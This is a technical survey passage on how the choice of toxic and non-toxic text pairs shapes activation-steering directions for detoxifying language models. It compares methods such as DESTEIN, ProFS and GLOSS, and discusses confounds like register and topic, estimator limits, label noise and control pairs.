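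The output vectors match the form that activations take at the end of the model, but an early layer may represent the same concept in another form. A direction from an early layer can therefore represent a concept and still map to random word fragments, so finding no toxic words near it is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent toxicity.

### Different toxicity directions for different domains

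The examples so far treat toxicity as one axis. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) trained separate vectors for insults, obscenity, identity hate, threats and other toxic comments. These vectors are the weights of a classifier trained on last-layer activations from GPT-2 large, rather than differences between matched pairs. The training data were the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for its classification contest.

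| Pair of categories | Cosine between their vectors |
|---|---|
| Insult and obscenity | 0.76 |
| Insult and identity hate | 0.44 |
| Identity hate and threat | 0.34 |
| Insult and threat | 0.25 |
| Obscenity and threat | 0.18 |

If toxicity were a single direction, all of these values would be close to 1. The average over all ten combinations was 0.36. Insults and obscenity probably look especially similar partly because they occur together. The data contain 18,209 labels for the four specific categories but only 15,294 toxic comments. Of those comments, 5,707 have no specific category, so many of the rest must have several.

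The vectors also differed in their nearest words. The insult and obscenity vectors mapped almost entirely to swear words. The identity-hate vector mapped to "gays", "homosexuals", "Jews" and "homophobia", and the threat vector to "murdering" and fragments of computer code. When Cho and colleagues added a training term that pushed the vectors apart, the average cosine fell to about 0.25. The threat vector's nearest words became "kill", "stabbing" and "deaths", but the identity-hate vector still mapped mainly to names of groups.

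These names are not toxic in themselves, but comments in the training data that attack a group usually name it. If the vector represents the mention as much as the attack, subtracting it could make a model avoid harmless sentences about gay people as well as hateful ones. Word lists alone can't show how much the vector represents each.

The category also affected how well a single vector worked. The preprint version, *DAPI* (2025), compares one general toxicity vector with a set of category vectors, from which the method picks the closest match at each step. The comparison used Perspective to score GPT-2 large's continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

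| Main category of the prompt | No steering | One general vector | Category vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

The single vector lowered the score by 48% for obscenity, 47% for insults, 41% for threats and 32% for identity hate. Cho and colleagues attribute these differences to imbalance in the training data, which contain 8,449 obscene comments, 7,877 insults, 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats.

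The imbalance explains the order of the results fairly well, but it cannot explain the whole gain, because category vectors also nearly halved the remaining toxicity for insults, one of the most common categories. Part of the gain must come from something else, perhaps from choosing a new vector at each step and skipping steps where none fits. The experiments used only versions of GPT-2, so it is unclear whether toxicity divides the same way in newer models.

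These results suggest that the mean difference over matched pairs represents whichever kinds of toxicity are most common in the corpus. If a tenth of the pairs concern identity hate and the rest are ordinary swearing, identity hate has a weight of one tenth in the average. Its weight is even lower in the corpora that lost most of their hateful posts during rewriting.

An attempt to find a direction using only text about minorities also failed. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a test on ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups. The researchers computed the difference between the toxic and harmless means and deleted that direction from a model's activations. The model stopped refusing outright to write toxic text, but it still did not write any. Deleting a second direction, computed from the differences between two models, made the output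 unintelligible. The researchers concluded that they had no valid linear direction for toxicity.

The test checked whether deleting the direction would release toxic output, which concerns how the model recognises harmful requests more than how it produces harmful text. The partial effect on refusals suggests that the first direction captured some of the model's reluctance to discuss toxic material. Given this result, we can't assume that every collection of toxic and harmless texts will produce a usable toxicity direction, though such a direction may still exist.

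### What no estimator can separate

The mean difference and the singular vectors failed in different ways in the worked example, which might suggest that a better estimator would succeed. For side attributes that always change together with toxicity, no better estimator exists. Let T be the toxicity direction and R the register direction, and suppose that pair i changes toxicity by tᵢ and register by rᵢ. Leaving out noise, its difference vector is

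dᵢ = tᵢT + rᵢR.

If register always changes in proportion to toxicity, so that rᵢ = c·tᵢ with the same non-zero c for every pair, then

dᵢ = tᵢ(T + cR).

Only the combination of toxicity and register, T + cR, appears in the data. Adding any vector w to T and subtracting w/c from R leaves every difference vector unchanged. Infinitely many choices of T and R therefore fit the pairs equally well, and no calculation on those pairs can identify the correct one.

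Training a classifier to tell the two halves apart has the same problem. The classifier may weight toxicity and formality differently from the mean difference, because it favours whichever property separates the halves more reliably. If formality varies less within each half than toxicity does, the classifier will rely more on formality. The weighting depends on how noisy each property is, not on which one is toxicity.

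*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this from another task, in which language models decided whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When the sentences contradicted each other, almost all the models' successes were "contradiction" answers and their failures were "entailment" answers. The difference between successes and failures was supposed to represent better reasoning, so it mainly captured the preference for one answer over the other instead. Using PCA instead of the mean did not help. Steering with the PCA vector still lowered accuracy to 44.2% on pairs where one sentence follows from the other.

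*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a simpler example from image generation, a vector for age computed from descriptions such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Age and gender change together in this pair, so steering with the vector changed both. Suppose half the pairs were instead "a young man" and "an old woman". Those pairs contain the same change in age but the opposite change in gender, so the same estimator would average out gender and leave age.

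Detoxification pairs are harder to balance this way, because few people write formal insults and then rewrite them as casual, polite remarks. Some pairs do keep the register, such as a ParaDetox rewrite that removes a swear word but leaves the slang. Suppose 10% of the pairs change toxicity but not register, and the rest change both by fixed amounts. Register can then be separated from toxicity only by measuring which pairs changed register. Even with those measurements, only the pairs that kept the register determine the estimate of T, so 500 pairs estimate it no better than those 50 would alone. Without them, SVD could show that the differences span two dimensions, but not which direction within those dimensions is toxicity.

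Texts from outside the pairs can supply the missing information too. In the experiment where Xenos and colleagues skewed the topics, their method also used texts for nine other concepts and suppressed directions along which those texts varied. The cosine with the topic direction fell from 0.849 to 0.071, although the method received no topic labels. This worked because the other texts varied in topic. A property that changes only with the target concept would have been much harder to detect.

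Testing whether steering works does not reveal what the direction contains either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason that applies even to perfectly matched pairs. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v on the model's output is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to activations at that layer. If some vector w has no effect, so that Jw = 0, then

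J(v + w) = Jv.

The vectors v and v + w steer the model identically but point in different directions, so the output alone is not enough to determine which of them represents the concept in the model.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 50 pairs for each of five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment. Adding random vectors at right angles to the mean difference hardly changed the measured trait. They also compared the mean difference with a PCA vector from the same pairs. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the texts they produced scored similarly. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. If both worked, they should have pushed sentiment in opposite directions, so a simpler explanation for the similar scores is that neither vector changed sentiment much.

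This limit and the mixing of toxicity and register have different practical consequences. A component that has no effect on the output matters for interpreting the direction but does no harm when steering. A register component changes the output, so it can be detected, but only by measuring the formality of the steered text as well as its toxicity. A toxicity score alone would improve similarly whether the model had become less insulting or had merely stopped using the casual language in which insults usually occur.

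## How the choice of pairs affects detoxification

Researchers compare sets of pairs by computing a direction from each set, steering a model with it, and scoring the text the model writes. They usually score only toxicity and fluency.

### Measures of toxicity and fluency

For each prompt, the model writes several continuations, typically 25, and a classifier gives each one a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these scores over all prompts. If s(i, k) is the score of continuation k of prompt i, and there are P prompts, then

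EMT = (1/P) Σᵢ maxₖ s(i, k).

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation. If each continuation independently had a 5% chance of being toxic, about 72% of prompts (1 − 0.95²⁵) would have at least one toxic continuation.

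The perplexity (PPL) of a text of T tokens is

PPL = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)].

A perplexity of 30 means the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. For DESTEIN, Li and colleagues scored the continuations with a slightly larger model from the same family. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text, although repetition can lower perplexity and an unusual topic can raise it.

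Stronger steering lowers toxicity but raises perplexity. One direction can therefore look better than another only because its steering strength was higher, so a fair comparison requires similar perplexity.

### DESTEIN's results and their cost

Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 large on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Prompts | EMT, before and after | TP, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
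|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.557, 0.203 | 0.567, 0.061 | 27.3, 37.8 |
| Toxic | 0.712, 0.264 | 0.839, 0.111 | 29.6, 41.0 |
| Harmless | 0.401, 0.142 | 0.296, 0.012 | 24.9, 34.6 |

DExperts came second on toxicity with an EMT of 0.270, but its perplexity was 74.4, about twice that of DESTEIN.

Perplexity rose by 39% on both toxic and harmless prompts, as one might expect from a method that adds the same vector to every text. Li and colleagues consider the rise on harmless prompts undesirable and suggest adding a toxicity classifier to steer the model only when necessary. However, a classifier applied only to the prompt would lose some of the detoxification, because 30% of the harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation without steering.

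Steering also made a larger model slightly worse at answering questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the accuracy of LLaMA2-13B fell from 0.557 to 0.530. Random guessing would give 0.250, so the model lost about 9% of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell most in the social sciences, from 0.634 to 0.598, and least in science and engineering, from 0.443 to 0.430. Fine-tuning the model on non-toxic text led to the same overall accuracy but reduced toxicity much less, lowering EMT from 0.543 to 0.473, compared with 0.353 for DESTEIN.

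The loss of fluency varied widely between models, even with the same steering strength and number of pairs. In MPT-7B, EMT fell from 0.506 to 0.291 while perplexity rose from 14.0 to 17.7. In OPT-6.7B, EMT fell only from 0.622 to 0.437, yet perplexity doubled from 16.1 to 33.3. A method of building pairs that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another. All of these models date from 2019 to 2023, and the effects may differ in newer ones.

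### Matching and the source of the texts

Li and colleagues changed one feature of the pairs at a time to see which ones mattered, testing GPT-2 large on 50 toxic and 50 harmless prompts. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on steering strength, in which the run at 0.4 gave the same figures as the first row.

| Texts used for the direction | EMT | TP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
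| Self-induced matched pairs | 0.203 | 0.04 | 39.4 |
| Self-induced texts without matching | 0.216 | 0.07 | 41.6 |
| ParaDetox pairs | 0.327 | 0.19 | 32.1 |
| Self-induced matched pairs, strength 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.11 | 32.1 |
| Self-induced matched pairs, strength 0.1 | 0.426 | 0.33 | 27.0 |

Using unmatched pairs raised EMT by only 0.013 and toxicity probability from 0.04 to 0.07, a difference of three prompts out of 100. Differences this small may be noise. In *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 large on toxic prompts and report that the highest score varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the method. Even with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.02, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error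 of up to 0.028, or less if the same prompts produce high scores in both runs.

A small effect is also expected, because the mean difference does not depend on which texts are paired. The DESTEIN paper describes the unmatched version only as "non-parallel pairs from the self-induced dataset". If its non-toxic texts were rewrites of other toxic texts from that dataset, both groups still had the same mix of topics on average, and breaking up the matched pairs only added sampling noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that matching is unnecessary when the toxic and non-toxic texts come from different sources. In that case, a difference in topic can dominate the direction, as it did when Xenos and colleagues skewed their data.

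Replacing the self-induced pairs with ParaDetox pairs had a much larger effect, raising EMT by 0.124. But the ParaDetox direction also disturbed the model less. At strength 0.3, the self-induced direction matched the ParaDetox direction's perplexity of 32.1 and had an EMT of 0.270. The gap at equal perplexity is therefore 0.057, which is less than half as large and only about two standard errors under the assumption above.

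The ParaDetox direction reached an EMT of 0.327 at a perplexity of 32.1. Linear interpolation between the self-induced direction's runs at strengths 0.1 and 0.3 suggests that it would reach the same toxicity at a perplexity of about 30.2, which is about two points better.

One likely reason for the original gap is that the two directions differ in length. DESTEIN multiplies the mean difference by a fixed strength without scaling it to a standard length. Most ParaDetox rewrites change only a word or two, so their difference vectors are probably shorter than those from GPT-4's full rewrites, and the same strength would then move the activations less. Retuning the strength for each set of pairs would make comparisons between them fairer.

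Li and colleagues conclude that self-induced pairs are important. This is plausible, because a model's own toxic output should resemble its later output more closely than other people's tweets do. But the ParaDetox pairs also differ from the self-induced pairs in other ways. Crowd workers, not GPT-4, wrote the rewrites, and the sentences are at most 20 tokens long instead of up to 100. The pairs were not selected for the highest scores from Perspective, which was later used to score the results. The experiment shows that the source of the pairs mattered more than matching, but not which difference between the sources was responsible.

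Two further sets of pairs would help show whether the advantage comes from self-induction or from GPT-4's rewriting. In the first, GPT-4 would rewrite the toxic sentences from ParaDetox, and in the second, crowd workers would rewrite GPT-2's toxic output. If only the first set showed the advantage, GPT-4's rewriting would be the cause, and if only the second did, self-induction would be.

The same experiments suggest that any distortion in the classifiers that weight the attention heads has little effect on the final score. Giving every head equal weight raised EMT only from 0.203 to 0.207. The classifiers still seem to be somewhat informative, since steering only the better-scoring half of the heads gave an EMT of 0.262 (perplexity 33.2), compared with 0.315 (perplexity 31.0) for the other half.

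### Continuations of the same opening

A language model can produce both halves of a pair by continuing the same opening in two ways. Lee, Bai and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs for GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

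Each pair begins with a prompt from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic half by choosing its most likely next token at every step. For the toxic half, PPLM combined GPT-2 with a toxicity classifier. It computed which change to GPT-2's activations would make the classifier more confident that the text was toxic, then shifted the activations that way as GPT-2 wrote. The aim is to sample a text y with attribute a according to

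p(y | a) ∝ p(y) · p(a | y),

where p(y) is the language model's own probability for the text and p(a | y) is the classifier's probability that the text has the attribute.

ProFS uses these pairs. Uppaal and colleagues describe the non-toxic halves as Wikipedia text, but according to Lee and colleagues, only the prompts come from Wikipedia, and GPT-2 wrote both continuations. The published examples contrast reference text with online reviews, and this difference probably arose during generation. GPT-2 tends to stay in an encyclopedic register when it continues a Wikipedia sentence, and pushing it towards toxicity seems to have changed the register as well.

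Unlike DESTEIN's pairs, these contain no trace of a second model's style. However, the two halves come from different generation procedures, and their content can differ after the opening. The classifier also determines which kind of toxicity PPLM produces. If it overestimates the toxicity of text about a subject, the toxic halves will tend to be about that subject.

Lee and colleagues trained this classifier on GPT-2's last-layer activations for 561,808 Jigsaw comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then subtracted the direction given by its weights from GPT-2's activations on 1,199 prompts that provoke highly toxic text. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.6. DPO training on the matched pairs gave a toxicity score of 0.208 and a perplexity of 23.3. Subtracting a direction learned from a large unmatched collection therefore came fairly close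 to training on matched pairs, at nearly equal perplexity. They did not test a mean-difference direction computed from the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether matched or unmatched data gives the better direction.

### One text under opposed instructions

Another option is to keep the text identical and change only what comes before it. Self-Detoxify (Leong et al., 2023) does this by comparing a prompt's attention activations with and without a negative prefix. The difference reflects only the effect of the cue, whereas DESTEIN's pairs combine that effect with the effect of changing the text.

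This method doesn't rewrite any text, so a rewriter can't change the topic or register within a pair. However, it has to compute a new direction for each prompt. In tests by Li and colleagues, it increased GPT-2 large's generation time by 73%, compared with 14% for DESTEIN, which computes its direction once in advance.

Published results for Self-Detoxify differ considerably. On toxic prompts with GPT-2 large, Li and colleagues report that it lowered EMT from 0.712 to 0.460, while Yi and colleagues report a drop from 0.762 to 0.607. Perplexity rose by 43% in Li's test and by 17% in Yi's, so stronger steering probably explains much of the difference. On LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the method raised perplexity from 17.7 to 84.0 and left EMT at 0.413. DESTEIN reached an EMT of 0.296 with a perplexity of 29.2.

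Yi and colleagues extended the idea to several kinds of toxicity at once. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model writes several continuations of the prompt.
2. The same model answers yes or no to whether each continuation contains a given kind of toxicity, such as an identity attack. The continuation with the highest probability of "yes" becomes the negative prefix for that kind, and the least toxic one becomes the positive prefix.
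3. The model reads the prompt after each prefix in turn. Subtracting the activation under the positive prefix from the activation under each negative prefix gives one vector per kind of toxicity.
4. The method merges these vectors. It keeps only the largest entries of each, chooses the sign with the greater total at each position, and takes the maximum of the entries that have this sign.

The method then subtracts the merged vector from the model's activations. On toxic prompts, this lowered GPT-2 large's EMT to 0.526, compared with 0.607 for Self-Detoxify, but perplexity was higher, at 22.9 instead of 15.2. The text also became more repetitive, as the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.82 without steering to 0.74, while Self-Detoxify kept it at 0.83. Human raters nevertheless found the new method's text more fluent than Self-Detoxify's. Without a comparison at equal perplexity, it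 is unclear how much of the lower toxicity came from separating the kinds of toxicity and how much from stronger steering.

All of these runs use the same prompt, but the prefixes are ordinary generated texts, so the vectors can also reflect differences in the prefixes' subject and style.

### Natural comments and unpaired collections

Toxic and clean comments that people wrote independently have none of the signs of editing. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from toxic and clean pairs derived from Civil Comments. They used it to add toxicity to synthetic conversations for research on violence against women and girls, because unsteered language models wrote abusers' messages too mildly. The method rewrites selected messages and steers more strongly as the abuse in the story escalates.

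Steering raised the average toxicity of the conversations, as scored by Detoxify, from 0.038 to 0.144. Pairs of natural comments can therefore produce a direction that affects toxicity in a recent system. Lyu and colleagues did not try other sources of pairs. They also did not steer in the opposite direction, and a vector that adds insults effectively may not remove them equally well.

Unpaired collections require even less preparation. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, used only texts that show the desired behaviour and a sample of the model's training data. Their starting point is that a model's activations are not centred on zero but share a large offset. They write each activation as

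x = αf + b + v,

where f is the desired behaviour, α its strength in that text, b the shared offset and v everything else. Averaging over many texts reduces v but leaves b. Mean-centring removes b by subtracting the average activation of the training sample:

z = mean(target texts) − mean(training sample).

The offset can hide the behaviour almost completely. When Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, the five words nearest to each average were the same for all three genres, and included "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the nearest words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical".

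In the detoxification experiment, GPT-2 small continued the first halves of toxic comments. The experiment compared two sets of target texts, non-toxic Jigsaw comments and "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5. The loving texts lowered toxicity the most but also made the continuations more positive. The non-toxic comments lowered toxicity without raising positive sentiment much. This is direct evidence that the choice of non-toxic texts determines which other attributes a steered model picks up. It also supports the worry about DESTEIN, which instructed GPT-4 to write in a positive manner.

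Mean-centring needs no toxic texts, but its direction can be close to the usual one. Suppose the training sample contained the same kinds of comments as the target texts, with a share q of toxic ones. Then

mean(non-toxic) − mean(sample) = q · [mean(non-toxic) − mean(toxic)].

This vector is the ordinary difference between the two groups, only shorter. A real training sample consists mostly of other kinds of text, so the direction also contains the difference between online comments and everything else. The prompts in this test were themselves comments, so a shift towards comment style would have been hard to notice. In a model that writes reports or letters, the same shift could make the text sound like online comments.

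### How many pairs are enough

Li and colleagues varied the number of pairs for DESTEIN, and Uppaal and colleagues did the same for ProFS with GPT-2 medium. The two toxicity scores are on different scales, so only the trends are comparable.

| Pairs | DESTEIN: EMT | DESTEIN: perplexity | ProFS: toxicity | ProFS: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.307 | 38.2 | 40.7% | 31.2 |
| 10 | 0.209 | 51.9 | 42.6% | 31.2 |
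| 20 | 0.203 | 39.4 | 38.7% | 32.0 |
| 40 | 0.229 | 43.1 | | |
| 50 | | | 30.6% | 31.4 |
| 60 | 0.213 | 43.4 | | |
| 100 | | | 28.6% | 32.4 |
| 500 | | | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | | | 26.6% | 32.3 |

DESTEIN gained little from using more than 10 to 20 pairs. Beyond that, its EMT varied between 0.203 and 0.229 with no clear trend. This spread of 0.026 is twice the 0.013 difference between matched and unmatched texts. Perplexity was much higher with 10 pairs than with 5 or 20, so results at that size probably still depended on which pairs were drawn. Li and colleagues report that repeated random draws all worked well, but they give no figures.

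ProFS improved with more pairs up to about 500, but 50 pairs achieved about four fifths of the reduction in toxicity that 500 did. Its results varied more with small samples, with a standard deviation over three runs of 6.8 percentage points for 10 pairs and 0.9 for 500. DPO needed far more data, lowering the toxicity score from 48.0% without editing to only 46.1% with 100 pairs and 37.6% with 500.

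No experiment has isolated why ProFS needs more pairs than DESTEIN, but the difference between their pairs suggests a reason. Every DESTEIN pair contains the same kind of contrast between a toxic and a non-toxic cue, and a few pairs are enough to estimate a constant difference. The two texts in a ProFS pair share little beyond their opening, so their subjects differ widely. The singular-vector estimator squares these differences, so with only five pairs, the top two vectors can easily reflect the pairs whose subjects differ most.

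### Swapped labels

Uppaal and colleagues also tested ProFS with the toxic and non-toxic texts swapped in some pairs. A swap changes a difference vector d to −d, which doesn't affect the singular-vector estimator because it squares the differences. The result still changes very slightly because ProFS also removes the average non-toxic activation, which includes some toxic texts after a swap. In GPT-2 medium, the average toxic and non-toxic activations point in almost the same direction, so including those texts has little effect.

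For the mean difference, a swap matters. If a random share p of the pairs are swapped, a share 1 − p contributes +d and a share p contributes −d. The expected average is

(1 − p) · mean(d) − p · mean(d) = (1 − 2p) · mean(d).

The direction stays the same but becomes shorter, which a greater steering strength can offset. The accidental differences between pairs do not shrink with it, because their signs are already random. Their size still falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many pairs. The second and third columns of the table are calculated this way, and the last two give the toxicity scores measured with 500 pairs.

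| Pairs swapped | Relative length of the mean difference | Pairs needed for the same accuracy | ProFS: toxicity | DPO: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 × | 26.8% | 37.6% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 × | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 × | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 × | 26.8% | 45.8% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 × | 27.3% | 48.0% |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | 28.2% | 51.4% |

ProFS hardly changed when pairs had their labels swapped, but DPO lost most of its effect once 20% to 30% of the pairs were swapped. With half swapped, DPO made the model more toxic than it had been before training. Uppaal and colleagues did not test a mean difference, but it should handle moderate labelling errors better than DPO's results might suggest. With 10% swapped, a mean difference from 32 pairs should be about as accurate as one from 20 correctly labelled pairs.

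Swapped labels are also an unusually convenient error, because a swapped pair still contains the right contrast, only in reverse. The faults that filters look for in real pairs, such as a rewrite that is still insulting or an original that was never insulting, leave no contrast in toxicity. If a share r of the pairs have this fault, the mean difference along the toxicity axis is multiplied by 1 − r, and so is the mean square that the singular-vector estimator uses, while the differences in subject remain.

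Suppose the differences between the halves of sound pairs have a mean square of 4 along the toxicity axis, and the mean square along the largest subject axis is 3. If more than a quarter of the pairs have no contrast in toxicity, the subject axis becomes the top singular vector. At that threshold, the mean difference would be only a quarter shorter along the toxicity axis, and with enough pairs it would still point the same way. The singular-vector estimator tolerates swapped labels, but it is still necessary to check that each pair has one toxic and one non-toxic half.

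## Removing and testing for what is not toxicity

If every rewrite makes a text both less toxic and more formal, no calculation on the pairs alone can separate the two changes. Separating them requires information from outside the pairs, such as texts in which formality and toxicity vary independently, or a separate measure of which directions represent toxicity.

### Balanced sets

The most direct remedy is to collect texts in which toxicity and register vary independently. This requires rude but harmless texts and hostile but polite ones, both of which rewriting corpora mostly lack. The four invented examples below all criticise the same report, so topic and sentiment stay roughly constant.

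| | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | "damn, this report's a mess, you idiot" | "Only a person of very limited intellect could have written this report." |
| Non-toxic | "damn, this report's a mess" | "This report contains serious errors." |

To estimate the toxicity direction, average the activations in each of the four cells, subtract non-toxic from toxic within each column, and average the two results. Suppose toxicity adds a vector T to an activation, casual language adds R, and casual toxic text has a further component I that neither property explains alone. Measured from the formal non-toxic texts, the four averages are

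toxic and casual: T + R + I  
toxic and formal: T  
non-toxic and casual: R  
non-toxic and formal: 0.

The register component R cancels within each column, so the casual column gives T + I, the formal column gives T, and their average is T + I/2. A pair that rewrites casual toxic text as formal non-toxic text gives T + R + I.

The difference between the two columns is I, so a balanced set also shows whether casual insults and formal contempt share a direction. If I is large, a single direction will suit neither very well.

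Averaging within each cell first matters when the cells differ in size. If 80% of the toxic texts and 20% of the non-toxic ones are casual, subtracting the overall non-toxic average from the overall toxic average leaves 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R in the direction, where R is the difference between casual and non-casual text.

HateCheck, a suite of posts written to test hate speech classifiers, could supply examples for the rarer cells because it includes posts that swear without expressing hate and posts that demean a group without swearing. However, its labels cover hate rather than toxicity, so an insult aimed at an individual counts as non-hateful. Anyone using HateCheck to estimate toxicity would have to relabel such insults first and keep the posts used for estimation separate from those used for testing.

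### Control pairs

Hostile formal texts are hard to collect in quantity. Control pairs avoid the need for them, because both texts in each pair are non-toxic and differ only in register, such as "gonna be late, sorry" and "I apologise, but I will be late". Averaging their differences gives a register direction r, which can then be removed from the toxicity direction z:

z′ = z − [(z·r)/(r·r)] r.

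In the earlier worked example, the rewriting pairs gave a direction with components of 2 for toxicity, 1.5 for informality and 1 for negative sentiment. The register control removes only the informality component. Removing the sentiment component requires separate control pairs, such as "the soup was lovely" and "the soup was bland".

| Direction | Toxicity, informality, negative sentiment | Cosine with the toxicity axis |
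|---|---|---|
| From rewriting pairs | (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.74 |
| After removing register | (2, 0, 1) | 0.89 |
| After removing sentiment too | (2, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

The toxicity component stays at 2 throughout, so steering with the same strength removes just as much toxicity. Projecting out (2, 0, 1) leaves a toxic text with 20% of its toxicity, compared with 45% for the original mixture.

These figures hold only if the control pairs contain no toxicity. Suppose the casual halves are slightly ruder than the formal ones, so that the control direction is (0.3, 1, 0). Removing it from (2, 1.5, 1) gives (1.42, −0.43, 1). The direction loses 29% of its toxicity component, and the cosine rises only to 0.79. The correction also removes too much informality, so steering against the new direction makes text more casual. The same kind of loss occurs when the control pairs are clean but the model's own toxicity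 and register directions overlap.

For the singular-vector estimator, the control direction should be removed from each difference vector before the decomposition. If it is removed afterwards, register may already have determined which singular vectors rank highest.

The closest evidence that such corrections work is the experiment by Xenos and colleagues, in which skewed data reduced steering performance and removing a known topic direction restored it. That experiment did not involve toxicity, and topic may be easier to separate from a concept than register is to separate from insults.

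### Cleaner contrasts

Better prompts can keep some side attributes out of the data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* corrected an age vector that also carried gender by having a language model write balanced pairs, such as descriptions of "a young person" and "an old person", and averaging the activations of only the words that expressed age. This separated age from gender better in the paper's example images. The paper made both changes together and did not measure how much each contributed.

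Averaging only the changed words could also help with toxicity pairs. If a rewrite replaces "idiots" with "people" and corrects the punctuation at the end, comparing only those two words excludes the punctuation in a model that reads from left to right. But it would miss contempt that builds up over a sentence, and it would still include the insult's register, since a swear word is informal as well as toxic.

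Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, warn that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format or task framing, and that a vector built from them may represent these differences instead of the concept. They built vectors that steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each prompt lists clues to one of the words. The two lists share clues such as "money" and "finance", but "bonds" appears only in the list for "treasury" and "teller" only in the list for "bank".

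They then removed pairs of lists that differed in length by more than two tokens, contained a clue that gave away the answer, or had another fault that GPT-4o found. They also removed near-duplicates and pairs whose two sides a linear classifier could not tell apart using the model's activations. About 130 of the 500 pairs for each combination of words remained.

The length limit would suit detoxification data, where the non-toxic half is usually shorter. The classifier check would be less useful, because a classifier can also separate the two halves by formality.

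### Projecting layer by layer: ProFS

Researchers can also keep the existing pairs and try to clean the estimated directions. At each layer it edits, ProFS removes the common-word component from the difference vectors, then finds their top singular vectors and projects those out of the weights. Uppaal and colleagues used a statistical method to narrow down how many singular vectors to keep, which most often suggested two or three, and chose the final number by cross-validation. The step that removes the common-word component could also remove register or sentiment directions found from control pairs, but ProFS does not include such pairs.

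The results depend heavily on which of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers the method edits.

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model much more toxic. The researchers chose higher layers, citing earlier work in which lower layers processed shallow features and higher layers encoded meaning. The difference vectors in the lower layers may therefore contain little specific to toxicity.

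A low toxicity score can also be misleading. When Uppaal and colleagues left the common-word component in, toxicity fell to 9.9%, far below the best result in the table, but only because the edited model wrote nonsense. DExperts, which changes word choice during generation, reached 13.9% with less damage, but its output had a perplexity of 26.4, compared with 18.5 for the unedited model and 19.0 for ProFS.

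To check general ability, the researchers gave larger models seven standard tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. OPT-6.7B and GPT-J-6B scored slightly higher after editing. Mistral 7B's published average fell from 64.2% to 63.6%, although its seven scores after editing average 63.2%. Its largest drop was three percentage points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

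### Combining layers: GLOSS

GLOSS starts with the same kind of difference vectors but pools candidate directions from all layers. It then uses a list of offensive words to decide which to keep:

1. Take the top singular vectors at every layer as candidates.
2. Find the m vocabulary tokens nearest to each candidate and calculate the share that appears on the list.
3. Keep the candidates whose share exceeds the mean of all shares by a chosen number of standard deviations.
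4. Use PCA to combine these into a smaller set of directions, and project that set out of the feed-forward weights.

For example, a candidate with six listed words among its ten nearest tokens scores 0.6. If the mean score is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, GLOSS keeps every candidate that scores above 0.3.

*Projecting Out the Malice* tests the method with 500 pairs on much newer models than GPT-2. The table gives toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, with perplexity in brackets. The last column shows the results of removing random directions instead, with the same number of dimensions as those GLOSS found and orthogonal to them.

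| Model | Unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | GLOSS without ranking | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 (10.6) | 0.317 (12.5) | 0.253 (11.4) | 0.298 (15.2) | 0.462 (13.8) |
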